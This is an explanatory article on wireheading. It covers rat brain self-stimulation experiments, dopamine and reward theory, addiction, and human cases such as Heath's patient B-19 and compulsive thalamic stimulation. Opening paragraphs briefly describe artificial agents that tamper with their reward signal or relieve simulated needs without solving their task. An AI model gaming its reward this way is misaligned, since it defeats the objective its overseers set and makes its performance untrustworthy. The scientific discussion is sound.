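# Wireheading in humans and animals: brain self-stimulation, addiction and hijacked reward

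## What is wireheading, and what would count as a human case of it?

Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal directly, without bringing about the outcomes that the signal normally tracks. A reward signal is the quantity that drives learning in a brain, or in a computer program that learns from reward. In an animal, it usually rises when something useful has happened, such as finding food or a mate. In the literal case of wireheading, an animal or person raises the signal without any such outcome, by pressing a switch that activates an electrode in a brain region that handles reward. Writers have since extended the term to drug addiction and to artificial agents that interfere with their own reward. People also describe gambling machines and very sweet food in similar terms.

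### A word from science fiction

The word is usually credited to the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven. His novella "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging*, reappeared in a collection that year as "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) retells the plot. In 2123 a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and still grinning, with an implant in his skull that had fed current to the pleasure centres of his brain. People in that world have little sympathy for "current addicts", because everyone who gets the implant knows that addiction will follow. The detective suspects that someone hooked his friend up against his will.

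Niven had real experiments on rats in mind. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat would press a lever to send current into its own brain, which researchers now call intracranial self-stimulation. In the version that reached fiction, the rats pressed the lever until they died. Writing on AI often repeats a milder version that still simplifies the history. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) traces the word "wireheading" to rats that neglected eating to activate the wire, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the rats as "even forgetting to eat and sleep".

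These writers saw in the rats a problem that could also arise in artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, which a reward function calculates from information about the state of the world. An agent might find it easier to interfere with that number than to do the task, which *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* calls "decoupling the reward from its intended referent". The meaning of "wireheading" varies between sources. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, uses the word only for tampering with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and has other names for fooling the sensors and for rewriting the reward function. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that relieved their simulated needs without solving their task.

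Another forum post, *Defining AI wireheading*, treats human wireheading as the clear case and defines it as artificial stimulation of part of the brain in place of genuine experiences. This definition fits an electrode, but it fits cocaine less well and hardly fits a slot machine, since the lights and occasional payout are genuine enough. To classify these cases, we need to know what normally happens between an event in the world and an animal's next decision.

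### From the outcome to the next choice

When a hungry animal bites into a ripe fruit, the sugar is the outcome that matters for its survival. Receptors on the tongue respond to the sugar, and the animal tastes something sweet. That sensation, combined with hunger, sets off a reward signal in the brain. The signal changes the connections between neurons so that the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did just beforehand, such as climbing the tree. The chain runs from outcome to sensation to reward signal, and then through learning to later choice.

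Psychologists call the strengthening step reinforcement. A consequence reinforces an action if the animal performs the action more often after experiencing that consequence. The definition does not require pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) cites evidence that cocaine addicts will, under some conditions, work for infusions too weak to give them any drug feeling and choose them over salt water.

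The brain also does not register the useful outcome directly. Berridge reviews studies in which rats could press a lever to pump nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some studies the rats did not press the lever, and in others they pressed for only about 30% of their normal calories. They did learn to press when a mouthful of saccharin came with each infusion, although the sweet taste alone was not enough either. The infusions alone were the reverse of wireheading, because the rats got the outcome without its usual sensation and showed little interest. Sweetness is a proxy reward, meaning a stimulus that usually accompanies what matters but can occur without it.

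Learning also depends on what the animal expected. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and in the simplest models it does all the teaching:

*error = reward received − reward expected*

*new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error*

Suppose the fruit is worth 10, the animal at first expects nothing, and the learning rate is one half. The first fruit gives an error of 10 and raises the expectation to 5. The second gives an error of 5 and the third an error of 2.5, after which the expectation is 8.75. If the fourth fruit is hollow, the error is −8.75 and the expectation falls. The animal thus learns less and less from an ordinary reward as it comes to predict it.

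Many dopamine neurons behave roughly like this error term. Dopamine is a chemical messenger between neurons, and the mesolimbic dopamine system consists of dopamine neurons in the midbrain that project to the nucleus accumbens and related regions of the forebrain. These neurons fire in a burst when a reward is a surprise, respond little when the animal fully expected it, and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive. The burst is the leading candidate for the brain's reward signal, if there is one, though it resembles the error more than the reward. An electrode that stimulated these neurons would therefore have the same effect as a better-than-expected outcome, and could keep having that effect even after the current became familiar.

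### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge divides reward into "wanting", "liking" and learning, and thinks dopamine drives "wanting" rather than "liking", as most people assume it does. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving a reward. "Wanting" is the motivational pull of a reward or its cues, and it tends to surge when a cue appears. His quotation marks show that neither need be conscious. Wanting without the marks is deliberate desire, based on what a person remembers and expects. The two kinds of wanting usually go together, but someone who has firmly decided to stop drinking can still feel the pull of a bar across the road.

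Dopamine seems to drive "wanting" rather than pleasure, contrary to what Berridge and his colleagues first believed. They measured "liking" in rats by their facial reactions, because rats, like human babies, make licking movements at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer "wanted" to eat, but still made the normal faces when given sugar. When stimulation promoted dopamine release, rats ate avidly but "liked" the food no more than before. In people, the drug L-DOPA raises brain dopamine without raising ratings of pleasure. Pleasure seems to depend on small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, which respond to opioids and several other messengers but never to dopamine. Berridge is defending his own theory, and a rat's face is an indirect measure of pleasure, but the human ratings support the same conclusion.

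Niven was guessing about neuroscience when he gave the dead man in his story a grin. Berridge suspects that the reward electrodes of the 1960s may not have caused much pleasure, though he is sure that they caused "wanting". Someone with such an electrode might press the button for hours without enjoying it.

### Where each candidate enters the chain

| Candidate | Where it enters | What it leaves in place |
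|---|---|---|
| Electrode in a reward region | At the reward signal | Learning and later choice |
| Addictive drug | At the reward signal or the receptors that receive it, with effects elsewhere in the brain too | Learning and later choice, though repeated use can alter both |
| Slot machine | At the outcome: the machine fixes which wins come and when | Everything from the senses onwards |
| Sweet food | At the sensation, which can be stronger than any fruit provides | The reward signal onwards; the calories are often real |
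| Imagined pleasure machine | At the sensation or at the feeling itself, depending on who tells the story | Whatever the storyteller stipulates |

Under the strict definition, stimulating the brain with an electrode is wireheading, and drugs come close. According to *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and counts substance addiction as a common human form of wireheading. Slot machines and sweets, by contrast, exploit a proxy from the outside, and the reward signal still responds to a real event that the brain senses through the eyes or the tongue.

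Dopamine agonists, a group of newer medicines for Parkinson's disease, are a purer chemical case than most street drugs. They act on dopamine receptors in place of dopamine itself, and *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives them as an example of wireheading proper. Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them, especially at high doses, develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby, and that the compulsions typically decline when the dose is lowered. Some patients also take far more of the medicine than their doctors intended. But many of the compulsions are directed at things in the world, and the patients took the drug to treat a disease, not to seek reward, so a drug can act directly on the reward signal without making that signal the thing a person pursues.

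Because nobody designed the brain, we also need to explain what it means for a reward signal to "track" an outcome. Sweetness is rewarding because ancestors who sought sugar left more descendants, so by evolution's standard the outcome that counts is reproduction. But nobody thinks of a couple who use contraception as wireheads, even though they get the reward without reproducing, because they wanted each other and got what they wanted. A reward that doesn't lead to reproduction is therefore not necessarily wireheading, or bad for the person.

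The pleasure machine differs from the other cases because its inventors define it by how it feels. It delivers what Berridge calls "liking", or pleasure, whereas the electrodes may have delivered mostly "wanting", the urge to seek a reward. A person's refusal of the imaginary machine is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with a real electrode.

### Addiction and substance use disorder

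Most people who come close to wireheading do so with drugs, and the records on them use clinical terms that don't refer to reward signals. The diagnosis in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, is substance use disorder. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) explain in *Addiction as a brain disease revised* that a person qualifies with two or more of eleven symptoms in the past year. Two or three symptoms make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. The symptoms include craving, tolerance, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, and giving up other activities for the drug. Two people can therefore both have the disorder without sharing any symptoms, and Heilig and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 1,100.

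Addiction is an older, everyday word with no agreed threshold, and DSM-5 does not set a number of symptoms at which it begins. Heilig and colleagues define it as being unable to regulate one's own consumption, and say clinicians usually have moderate or severe cases in mind. In their account, some people who use at hazardous levels have a substance use disorder, and some of those have an addiction. "Unable" is a strong word, since they accept that addicted people can remain sensitive to alternative rewards. A more cautious definition, which also covers gambling, is persistent use or behaviour that a person struggles to regulate despite serious harm.

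Whether addiction looks like wireheading can depend on which cases a writer counts. If mild cases are included, addiction will seem easy to quit. A writer who describes only the most severe cases will find something closer to Larry Niven's fictional wirehead, who starves to death in his armchair while a current stimulates the pleasure center of his brain.

### Three questions

The debate over whether creatures that learn from reward will pursue the reward signal itself draws on evidence from rats pressing levers, people in treatment, and philosophers' imaginary machines. These cases bear on three different questions: whether the signal reinforces behaviour once an animal or a person has experienced it, whether it goes on to displace everything else, and whether an informed agent would choose it beforehand. For the same stimulus, the answer to any one of these can be yes while the answers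 to the others are no, so the following sections answer them separately.

Many ordinary things are reinforcing, such as coffee or a song that someone plays again. If a rat presses a lever more often when pressing delivers current to its brain, the current reinforces pressing, but this doesn't show what else the rat would give up for it.

To test for displacement, an experimenter has to offer food, company or some other reward alongside the signal and see what the animal gives up, because a rat alone in a box with one lever has very little to give up. In people, the symptom of giving up other activities is a partial version of displacement. It is only one of the eleven symptoms of substance use disorder, so a person can have even a severe disorder without it.

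A person choosing beforehand relies on a prediction of what the signal will do and on the values they hold before it can change them. Niven's detective knows exactly what the current does to a man once it is on, but still doubts that his friend would have asked for it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard uses methamphetamine as an example. He expects that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. Because he values them now, he has a reason to refuse the drug even if he believes it would be rewarding. This reason depends on foreseeing the change, and Hibbard grants that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world is in trouble anyway and might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer. Someone who wrongly expects to use the drug for a month and then stop, with health and marriage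 intact, does not have Hibbard's reason to refuse it.

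## Will an animal give up everything else to stimulate its own brain?

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began at McGill University in Montreal, where James Olds, a psychologist with little training in physiology, arrived in 1953. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Olds meant to study a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. In his first rat, Olds placed the electrode much too far forward. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recalls the discovery that followed as "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". The rat died before anyone could examine its brain, so the only evidence of the electrode's position was an X-ray of the skull, which suggested that it was in or near the septal area, a region near the front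 of the brain.

Olds gave the rat a brief pulse of current whenever it entered one corner of a large box. The rat kept returning to that corner, eventually wandered off and fell asleep, and the next day seemed keener than before. Olds could steer it to another corner within five minutes by rewarding each step in the right direction with a pulse. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received current halfway down the right arm, where it stopped every time and never went on to the food.

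Milner then built a box with a lever, which the laboratory didn't have, so that a rat could deliver the current itself. Olds and Milner (1954) published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. After half an hour, Olds switched off the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

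### How hard do they work?

Four years later, Olds had mapped much of the rat brain (*Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, 1958). In one early survey, he and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for the current at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11. Because the pedal lay where a rat would stand to look out of the box, even a rat that got nothing for pressing hit it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour after that. Olds counted 200 or more presses an hour as a sign of reward. Above that level, the rate depended heavily on where the electrode was.

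| Position of the electrode | Presses an hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | around 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Animals stimulate themselves fastest at sites along the medial forebrain bundle, a thick cable of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and connects the forebrain with the midbrain. Most later studies have used this bundle.

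To measure how much pain a rat would tolerate, Olds and his colleagues put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. The rat could take three pulses at one lever and then had to cross the grid for three more. The experimenters increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured much more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after a day without eating, and Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later popular article by Olds, gives the figure as four times as much shock. The two figures may measure different things, but the later article omits the qualifier "in some cases".

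Some rats also pressed until they were exhausted. One, with its electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then stopped to sleep and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down much sooner. One pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the current was available all day. Writers who retell the story usually mean the hypothalamic rats.

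### Do they starve?

The starvation claim comes from experiments that allowed the rats very little time to eat. Routtenberg, a former student of Olds, and Lindy published one of the first reports, *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). Olds describes an experiment of this kind in his popular article. The rats could work for food for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed. When a second pedal offered brain stimulation in the same period, they almost gave up food, and by Olds's account they would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

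With so little time, every minute the rat spent at the stimulation pedal shortened its only meal of the day. It also got the current at once, while the effects of a missed meal came hours later, in another cage. The experiment shows that stimulation could beat food at that moment, even for a very hungry animal, but it doesn't show how a rat would divide a whole day between the two.

Even when rats had limited time to press for either brain stimulation or food, many kept eating. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats half an hour a day in which to press one lever for current and another for water, with no water at any other time. They later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept pressing for both. All 16 had already shown they would work for the current, since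 the experimenters had dropped six other rats for pressing too little.

The two groups had electrodes in different places. Of the eight rats that gave up food and water, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and one had an electrode in the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region that contains many of the dopamine neurons. None of the other eight rats had an electrode in the bundle. The rats that gave up food and water had also pressed faster for current before they had to choose, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the electrode's position from that of the reward's strength.

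Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current took away the rats' hunger or left them too agitated to eat. They recorded when each rat received pulses while it could choose between stimulation and food or water. Later they played the same pattern back into its brain without it having to press a lever for the current, and only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank about as much as they did without any current. They were still hungry and able to eat, so they had gone without because they were busy pressing for stimulation.

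In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat press a lever for brain stimulation whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total. The experimenters ended the test and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped. But a rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have left the lever to drink, and presumably to eat and sleep as well. Its average was a quarter to a half of the one or two presses a second that Olds saw at his best sites, which leaves plenty of time for other things. This is only one rat, but its survival is evidence against the idea that unlimited stimulation is always fatal.

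When experimenters have let rats choose between brain stimulation and sugar pellets, some have clearly preferred the sugar. So a rat may give up nearly everything else for stimulation if the electrode is in the right place and the time for eating is very short, but neither condition is typical.

### Why counting presses misleads

Olds explained some of the differences in the table of press rates by how cells were arranged around the electrode tip, so the rates are not simply a measure of how much the rats valued each site. A stronger current reaches cells further from the tip. If reward cells surround the tip in every direction, more current stimulates more of them and the rat presses faster. If only a thin band responds, extra current adds nothing, as in one of Olds's rats, whose rate rose abruptly at 10 microamperes and stayed flat up to 150. In other places a stronger current spread into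 cells whose stimulation was unpleasant, and the rate dipped.

That may help explain why rats do not always turn the current up. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that each delivered a pulse, but one also raised the current slightly for the next pulse and the other lowered it. Two rats switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds for hours.

There is also a limit to how fast a rat can press. A drug that makes stimulation more rewarding will hardly change the press rate of a rat already near that limit, and a drug that makes the rat clumsy will lower the rate without changing the reward. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, describe how researchers tried to get round these problems. Peter Shizgal's laboratory at Concordia University, also in Montreal, has worked on them for decades.

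The first improvement was to vary the strength of the stimulation, usually the number of pulses per second, and find how much a rat needed before it would press at a chosen rate. If a drug lets the rat reach that rate with fewer pulses, the stimulation seems to have become more rewarding. But putting a weight on the lever also changes the number of pulses the rat needs, even though it doesn't change the reward.

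Shizgal's group therefore also varies how long, in total, the rat must hold the lever down to get a train of pulses. The experimenters record what share of its time the rat spends holding the lever rather than resting, grooming or exploring. They repeat this at many stimulation strengths and required holding times, and plot the share of time as a surface that looks like the corner of a plateau, which they call the reward mountain.

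Suppose a rat spends half its time working for a train of 100 pulses a second that requires four seconds of holding. One drug might make 70 pulses a second as good as 100 were before. Another might leave the effect of each pulse unchanged but double the value of the resulting reward, so that the rat will hold for eight seconds. If the experimenter varies only the pulse rate, the two drugs look alike, because both make the rat work harder for a middling train. But once the pulse rate is high enough that the reward stops growing, the first drug makes no difference, while the second still doubles the time the rat will hold. The first drug therefore shifts the mountain along the strength axis, and the second shifts it along the holding-time axis.

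A shift along the price axis could still mean that the reward is worth more, that holding the lever feels like less effort, or that grooming has become less attractive. Pallikaras and Shizgal acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these possibilities.

### What does the current stimulate?

An electrode in the medial forebrain bundle mainly excites fast fibres insulated with a fatty substance called myelin, which do not release dopamine. Researchers found this by measuring how quickly the relevant fibres recover and conduct. The popular explanation had long been that the current excites dopamine fibres directly, but those fibres are thin and lack myelin, so brief pulses do not excite them easily. Drugs that affect dopamine nevertheless change how hard rats will work for the stimulation. The obvious explanation was that the insulated fibres excite the dopamine neurons, which then produce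 the reward.

Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *Dopamine and Beyond*, argue that measurements of the reward mountain rule out the idea that the electrical signal must pass through dopamine neurons to become a reward. When rats worked for electrical stimulation, drugs that boosted or blocked dopamine moved the mountain along the price axis, but in 27 of 32 rats across four studies they did not move it along the strength axis. In another experiment, researchers gave dopamine neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that they could excite only those neurons with light. A drug that boosts dopamine then moved the mountain along both axes. If the electrical signal had to pass through the dopamine neurons, the same kind of drug should have had the same kind of effect in both experiments.

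Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore propose a convergence model, in which the insulated fibres and the dopamine neurons carry reward signals along separate routes that meet before the rat decides what to do. They are defending their own laboratory's model, which depends on a particular mathematical interpretation of how rats spend their time. But older evidence also counts against a single dopamine route, since rats can still learn simple movements to earn stimulation after extensive damage to the forebrain areas where dopamine fibres end. If the model is right, Olds's electrodes did something more complicated than produce a false reward prediction error.

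### Why don't they get enough?

A meal ends partly because eating changes the body. Electrical stimulation delivers no calories or water, so nothing in the stomach or blood ends the session. Rossi and Stutz's rats were as hungry after free stimulation as before it, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for why rats with electrodes further forward did slow down.

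How much a rat will press for the current still depends on the state of its body. Olds found that rats with electrodes at some sites pressed more when they were hungry. One averaged 200% more presses at 10 microamperes, though the difference vanished at higher currents. At another site, a castrated rat pressed for a weak current while testosterone injections kept its hormone level high, but ignored a much stronger current when the level fell. In these animals, the current seems to have reached systems that normally handle food or sex, without satisfying the need.

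A rat's drive for stimulation also depends on how recently it had some. A few free pulses just before a trial make it work harder for more, an effect researchers call priming. In one experiment, thirsty rats chose between a maze arm that led to water and one that led to stimulation. They chose stimulation right after free pulses but water after a long delay. Some of what looks like an overwhelming preference is therefore a short-lived effect of the last pulses, which the rat renews each time it stimulates itself.

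But rats don't need priming to seek the current. In a maze experiment, Olds timed each rat's first run of the day, before it had received any stimulation. The average fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, because the rats remembered the stimulation at the end of the maze.

### Working for it without "liking" it

Olds wrote that his first rat had "an excited and happy look", and he called the regions he had found pleasure centres. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) should have raised doubts about that name. It reports that every rat that began to eat when the experimenter switched on the current also worked hard to switch it on for itself. If the current made the rats hungry, it is unclear why they would work for it.

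In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current made rats eat more by making food taste better. As the previous section mentioned, the stimulated rats ate more but showed no more "liking" in their faces. Rats may likewise have felt a strong urge to press the lever without getting much pleasure from it. The experiment suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the rats' faces were responding to taste, and the current could have been pleasant in some other way. Unlike rats, patients with electrodes can describe what they feel.

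### A signal that teaches and a signal worth working for

The classic electrodes excited a mixture of fibres, so those experiments can't show whether an animal would work for the dopamine signal alone. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used light to stimulate only dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Six rats received one-second trains of 20 pulses a second, roughly the rate at which these neurons fire when a reward is unexpected. Five received 50 a second, which is above the natural range but common in self-stimulation experiments.

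Each rat first learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with stimulation. It then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation, and the number of presses required rose from one to an average of five and then ten. The 50-pulse rats worked about as hard for stimulation as for food. The 20-pulse rats pressed for stimulation when one press earned a train of pulses, but they largely gave up when it took more presses, although they kept working for food.

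Finally, the experimenters played the two sounds while neither lever delivered anything. The sound for pellets made rats in both groups press the pellet lever more. The sound for stimulation made rats in the 50-pulse group press the stimulation lever more, so they had apparently learned to expect that particular reward. It didn't increase pressing on either lever in the 20-pulse group.

The weaker stimulation still affected learning. In a separate experiment, Millard and colleagues gave nine rats a new sound alongside a light that already predicted food. Rats normally learn little about such a sound because it adds no new information. When a 20-pulse train accompanied the food, however, the rats learned that the sound predicted the food. They responded less to the sound after the experimenters made that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, so they had learned which food to expect.

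The two kinds of train made the dopamine neurons fire about the same number of times, but the faster one packed the firing into a shorter burst and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The groups were small, and the dopamine measurements came from only three rats. If the result holds up, a dopamine burst of roughly natural size can teach a rat about food even if the rat won't work hard for the burst itself.

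## What did patients do when they could stimulate their own reward regions?

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began electrically stimulating patients' brains in 1950, before Olds and Milner tried it on rats. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, estimates that the programme included about 100 patients over three decades. Early on, some patients with schizophrenia found the stimulation pleasant, but Heath missed the significance of this. Baumeister (2006), in *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure*, attributes this to the theory of schizophrenia that Heath already held. Heath did not report on patients who could stimulate themselves by pressing a button until the early 1960s.

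### The first two patients with a button

Heath described two such patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), and Delgado gives some details of what they did in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). One was a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. He had a small stimulator with buttons for several sites in his brain, and a counter recorded his presses for 17 weeks. He pressed most often for a site in the septal region, the area that Olds thought he had reached in his first rat. The man said the button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

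The other patient had epilepsy. According to Delgado, he too stimulated his septal region the most, enjoyed it, and often had sexual thoughts while doing so.

Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The man with narcolepsy had at least two possible reasons. The current kept him awake, and he always felt close to orgasm.

Delgado, who implanted electrodes in patients himself, also summarises another team's results from 643 electrode contacts in 65 people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. At 360 of the contacts, the current made patients relaxed, comfortable or a little sleepy. At about 200 it was unpleasant. Only eight produced euphoria well beyond the normal range, and patients laughed out loud and wanted more. At three others, patients enjoyed the current at first, then felt completely satisfied and refused any more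 for a while. So brain stimulation can sometimes satisfy people, though it rarely seemed to satisfy rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part in the experiment. Heath implanted electrodes in several regions, including the septal area, and let B-19 control the current for limited periods.

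Retellings differ on how often B-19 pressed the button. Scientific American quotes three totals from a 1972 paper by Heath: 1,200 presses in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 on two other occasions. BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* mentions only the 1,500, while Gizmodo gives 850 in three hours, which matches none of Heath's totals. Heath's own numbers are more reliable. At 1,200 presses in three hours, B-19 pressed about 400 times an hour, or once every nine seconds. Olds's fastest rats pressed about 17 times as often, though the comparison is rough because each press may not have delivered the same amount of current in both cases.

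B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and Heath wrote that the patient "protested each time the unit was taken from him". *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence, but it combines his own reports with the researchers' impressions.

Heath and his co-author Charles Moan also wanted to make B-19 heterosexual, at a time when American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder. Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a woman to have sex with him while electrodes stimulated his septal region. Heath called the treatment a success and pointed to a ten-month affair that B-19 later had with a married woman. But in Colvile (2016), *The man who fried gay people’s brains*, John Goethe, who worked with Heath and knew B-19, describes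 him as "sort of asexual" and not very interested in sex with anyone.

Bill Rushton, a journalist who wrote about the case in the 1970s, suggested that B-19 had accepted the "cure" in exchange for leniency on the drug charge. Goethe denied this and said B-19 had approached Heath for help with his sexuality. Even if Goethe is right, a man in custody would find it hard to refuse his doctor or tell him that the treatment isn't working.

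Elliot Valenstein, whose rat experiments are described in the previous section, argued in a 1973 book that Heath had no proper controls and read what he wanted into his data. Some people told Valenstein that many of the patients pressed the button because they thought Heath wanted them to, and that they didn't really enjoy it. This is second-hand, but Colvile describes something similar in another of Heath's projects. Heath believed that schizophrenia was caused by a substance in the blood, which he called taraxein. People began to act as if they had the illness when Heath gave them taraxein, but not when other doctors did. Heath's colleague James Eaton concluded that the recipients had been doing what they realised Heath wanted.

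B-19's presses and protests are therefore weak evidence of how rewarding the current was. He may well have enjoyed it, but the experiment gave him other reasons to press and to say he enjoyed it.

### A woman who could turn up the current

The most severe case came from a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays touch and other sensations from the body. She had her own stimulator and could adjust its strength. Soon after the operation, she noticed the current also produced erotic sensations. She liked it best at 75% of the maximum strength, with short bursts at full power, although it never brought her to orgasm.

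Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes Portenoy's description of what followed. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years, her compulsive use came with frequent anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, and almost complete inactivity.

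She also tried to stop, at times begging others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. In Berridge's terms, she still "wanted" the stimulation even though she deliberately wanted to stop. Her requests for limits were attempts at precommitment, which is discussed in a later section.

She comes closest of all these patients to Niven's wirehead. She stimulated herself at home for years, and it displaced much of her life. But her electrode was in a sensory part of the thalamus, outside the classic reward regions, so the current may have produced an intense bodily sensation that her reward system then processed normally. She also had severe pain, and each session may have relieved it as well as arousing her. Portenoy took the case as proof that a person can become addicted to brain stimulation. It does show that this is possible, but we can't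 tell from one patient how often it would happen.

*Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, 2006) describes a milder case, in which a patient had an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a region that helps control movement. According to Mind Hacks, switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became quite fond of it.

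### When a doctor sets the level

In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin sends pulses continuously to the electrodes, and a clinician sets their strength from outside the body. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and some have tried it for severe psychiatric illness. Patients can ask for more current, but they usually can't increase it themselves.

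In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published the case of a patient who asked for stronger stimulation. He was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, and he had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a main target of the brain's dopamine neurons. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes how, after the man came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of ten. At one volt, he rated his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At four volts, his well-being reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At five volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7.

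They agreed on three volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he felt fine, but asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. The man gave in and went home. He eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and nobody seems to know what happened to him.

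The day after he had felt perfect happiness, he asked for only a little more stimulation. He had already found that the highest setting made him anxious. But a doctor controlled the voltage, so nobody knows whether he would have stopped there if he had controlled it himself.

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys received a similar request from a young woman with OCD. Her compulsions had not eased, but at one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged him to leave it there because she finally felt well. Denys switched it off and told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy.

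The current itself may have produced her wish to keep it, which is the same worry Hibbard had about methamphetamine. But people also ask to continue treatments that have helped them, and a symptom scale can miss the benefit. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), de Haan, Rietveld, Denys and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Some patients whose symptom scores had hardly changed said their lives had become much more liveable, in some cases enough to make the difference between being suicidal and not.

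The most common change these patients described was a drop in anxiety, often within seconds or minutes. Many also felt more cheerful and hopeful, and several said they felt lighter, as if a burden had gone. Earlier studies had found that some OCD patients go through hypomania, an unusually high and energetic mood that falls short of mania. De Haan and colleagues, who reviewed those studies, report that it usually lasted no more than a few days and went away when doctors adjusted the settings.

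Some psychiatrists now stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, where stimulation made Olds's rats press fastest, to treat severe depression that has resisted other treatments. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) describe several studies in which a substantial proportion of patients improved immediately and stayed better. In some cases the depression quickly returned when the current stopped and lifted again when it resumed. But by then, longer randomised trials had not shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation, and researchers disagree about why.

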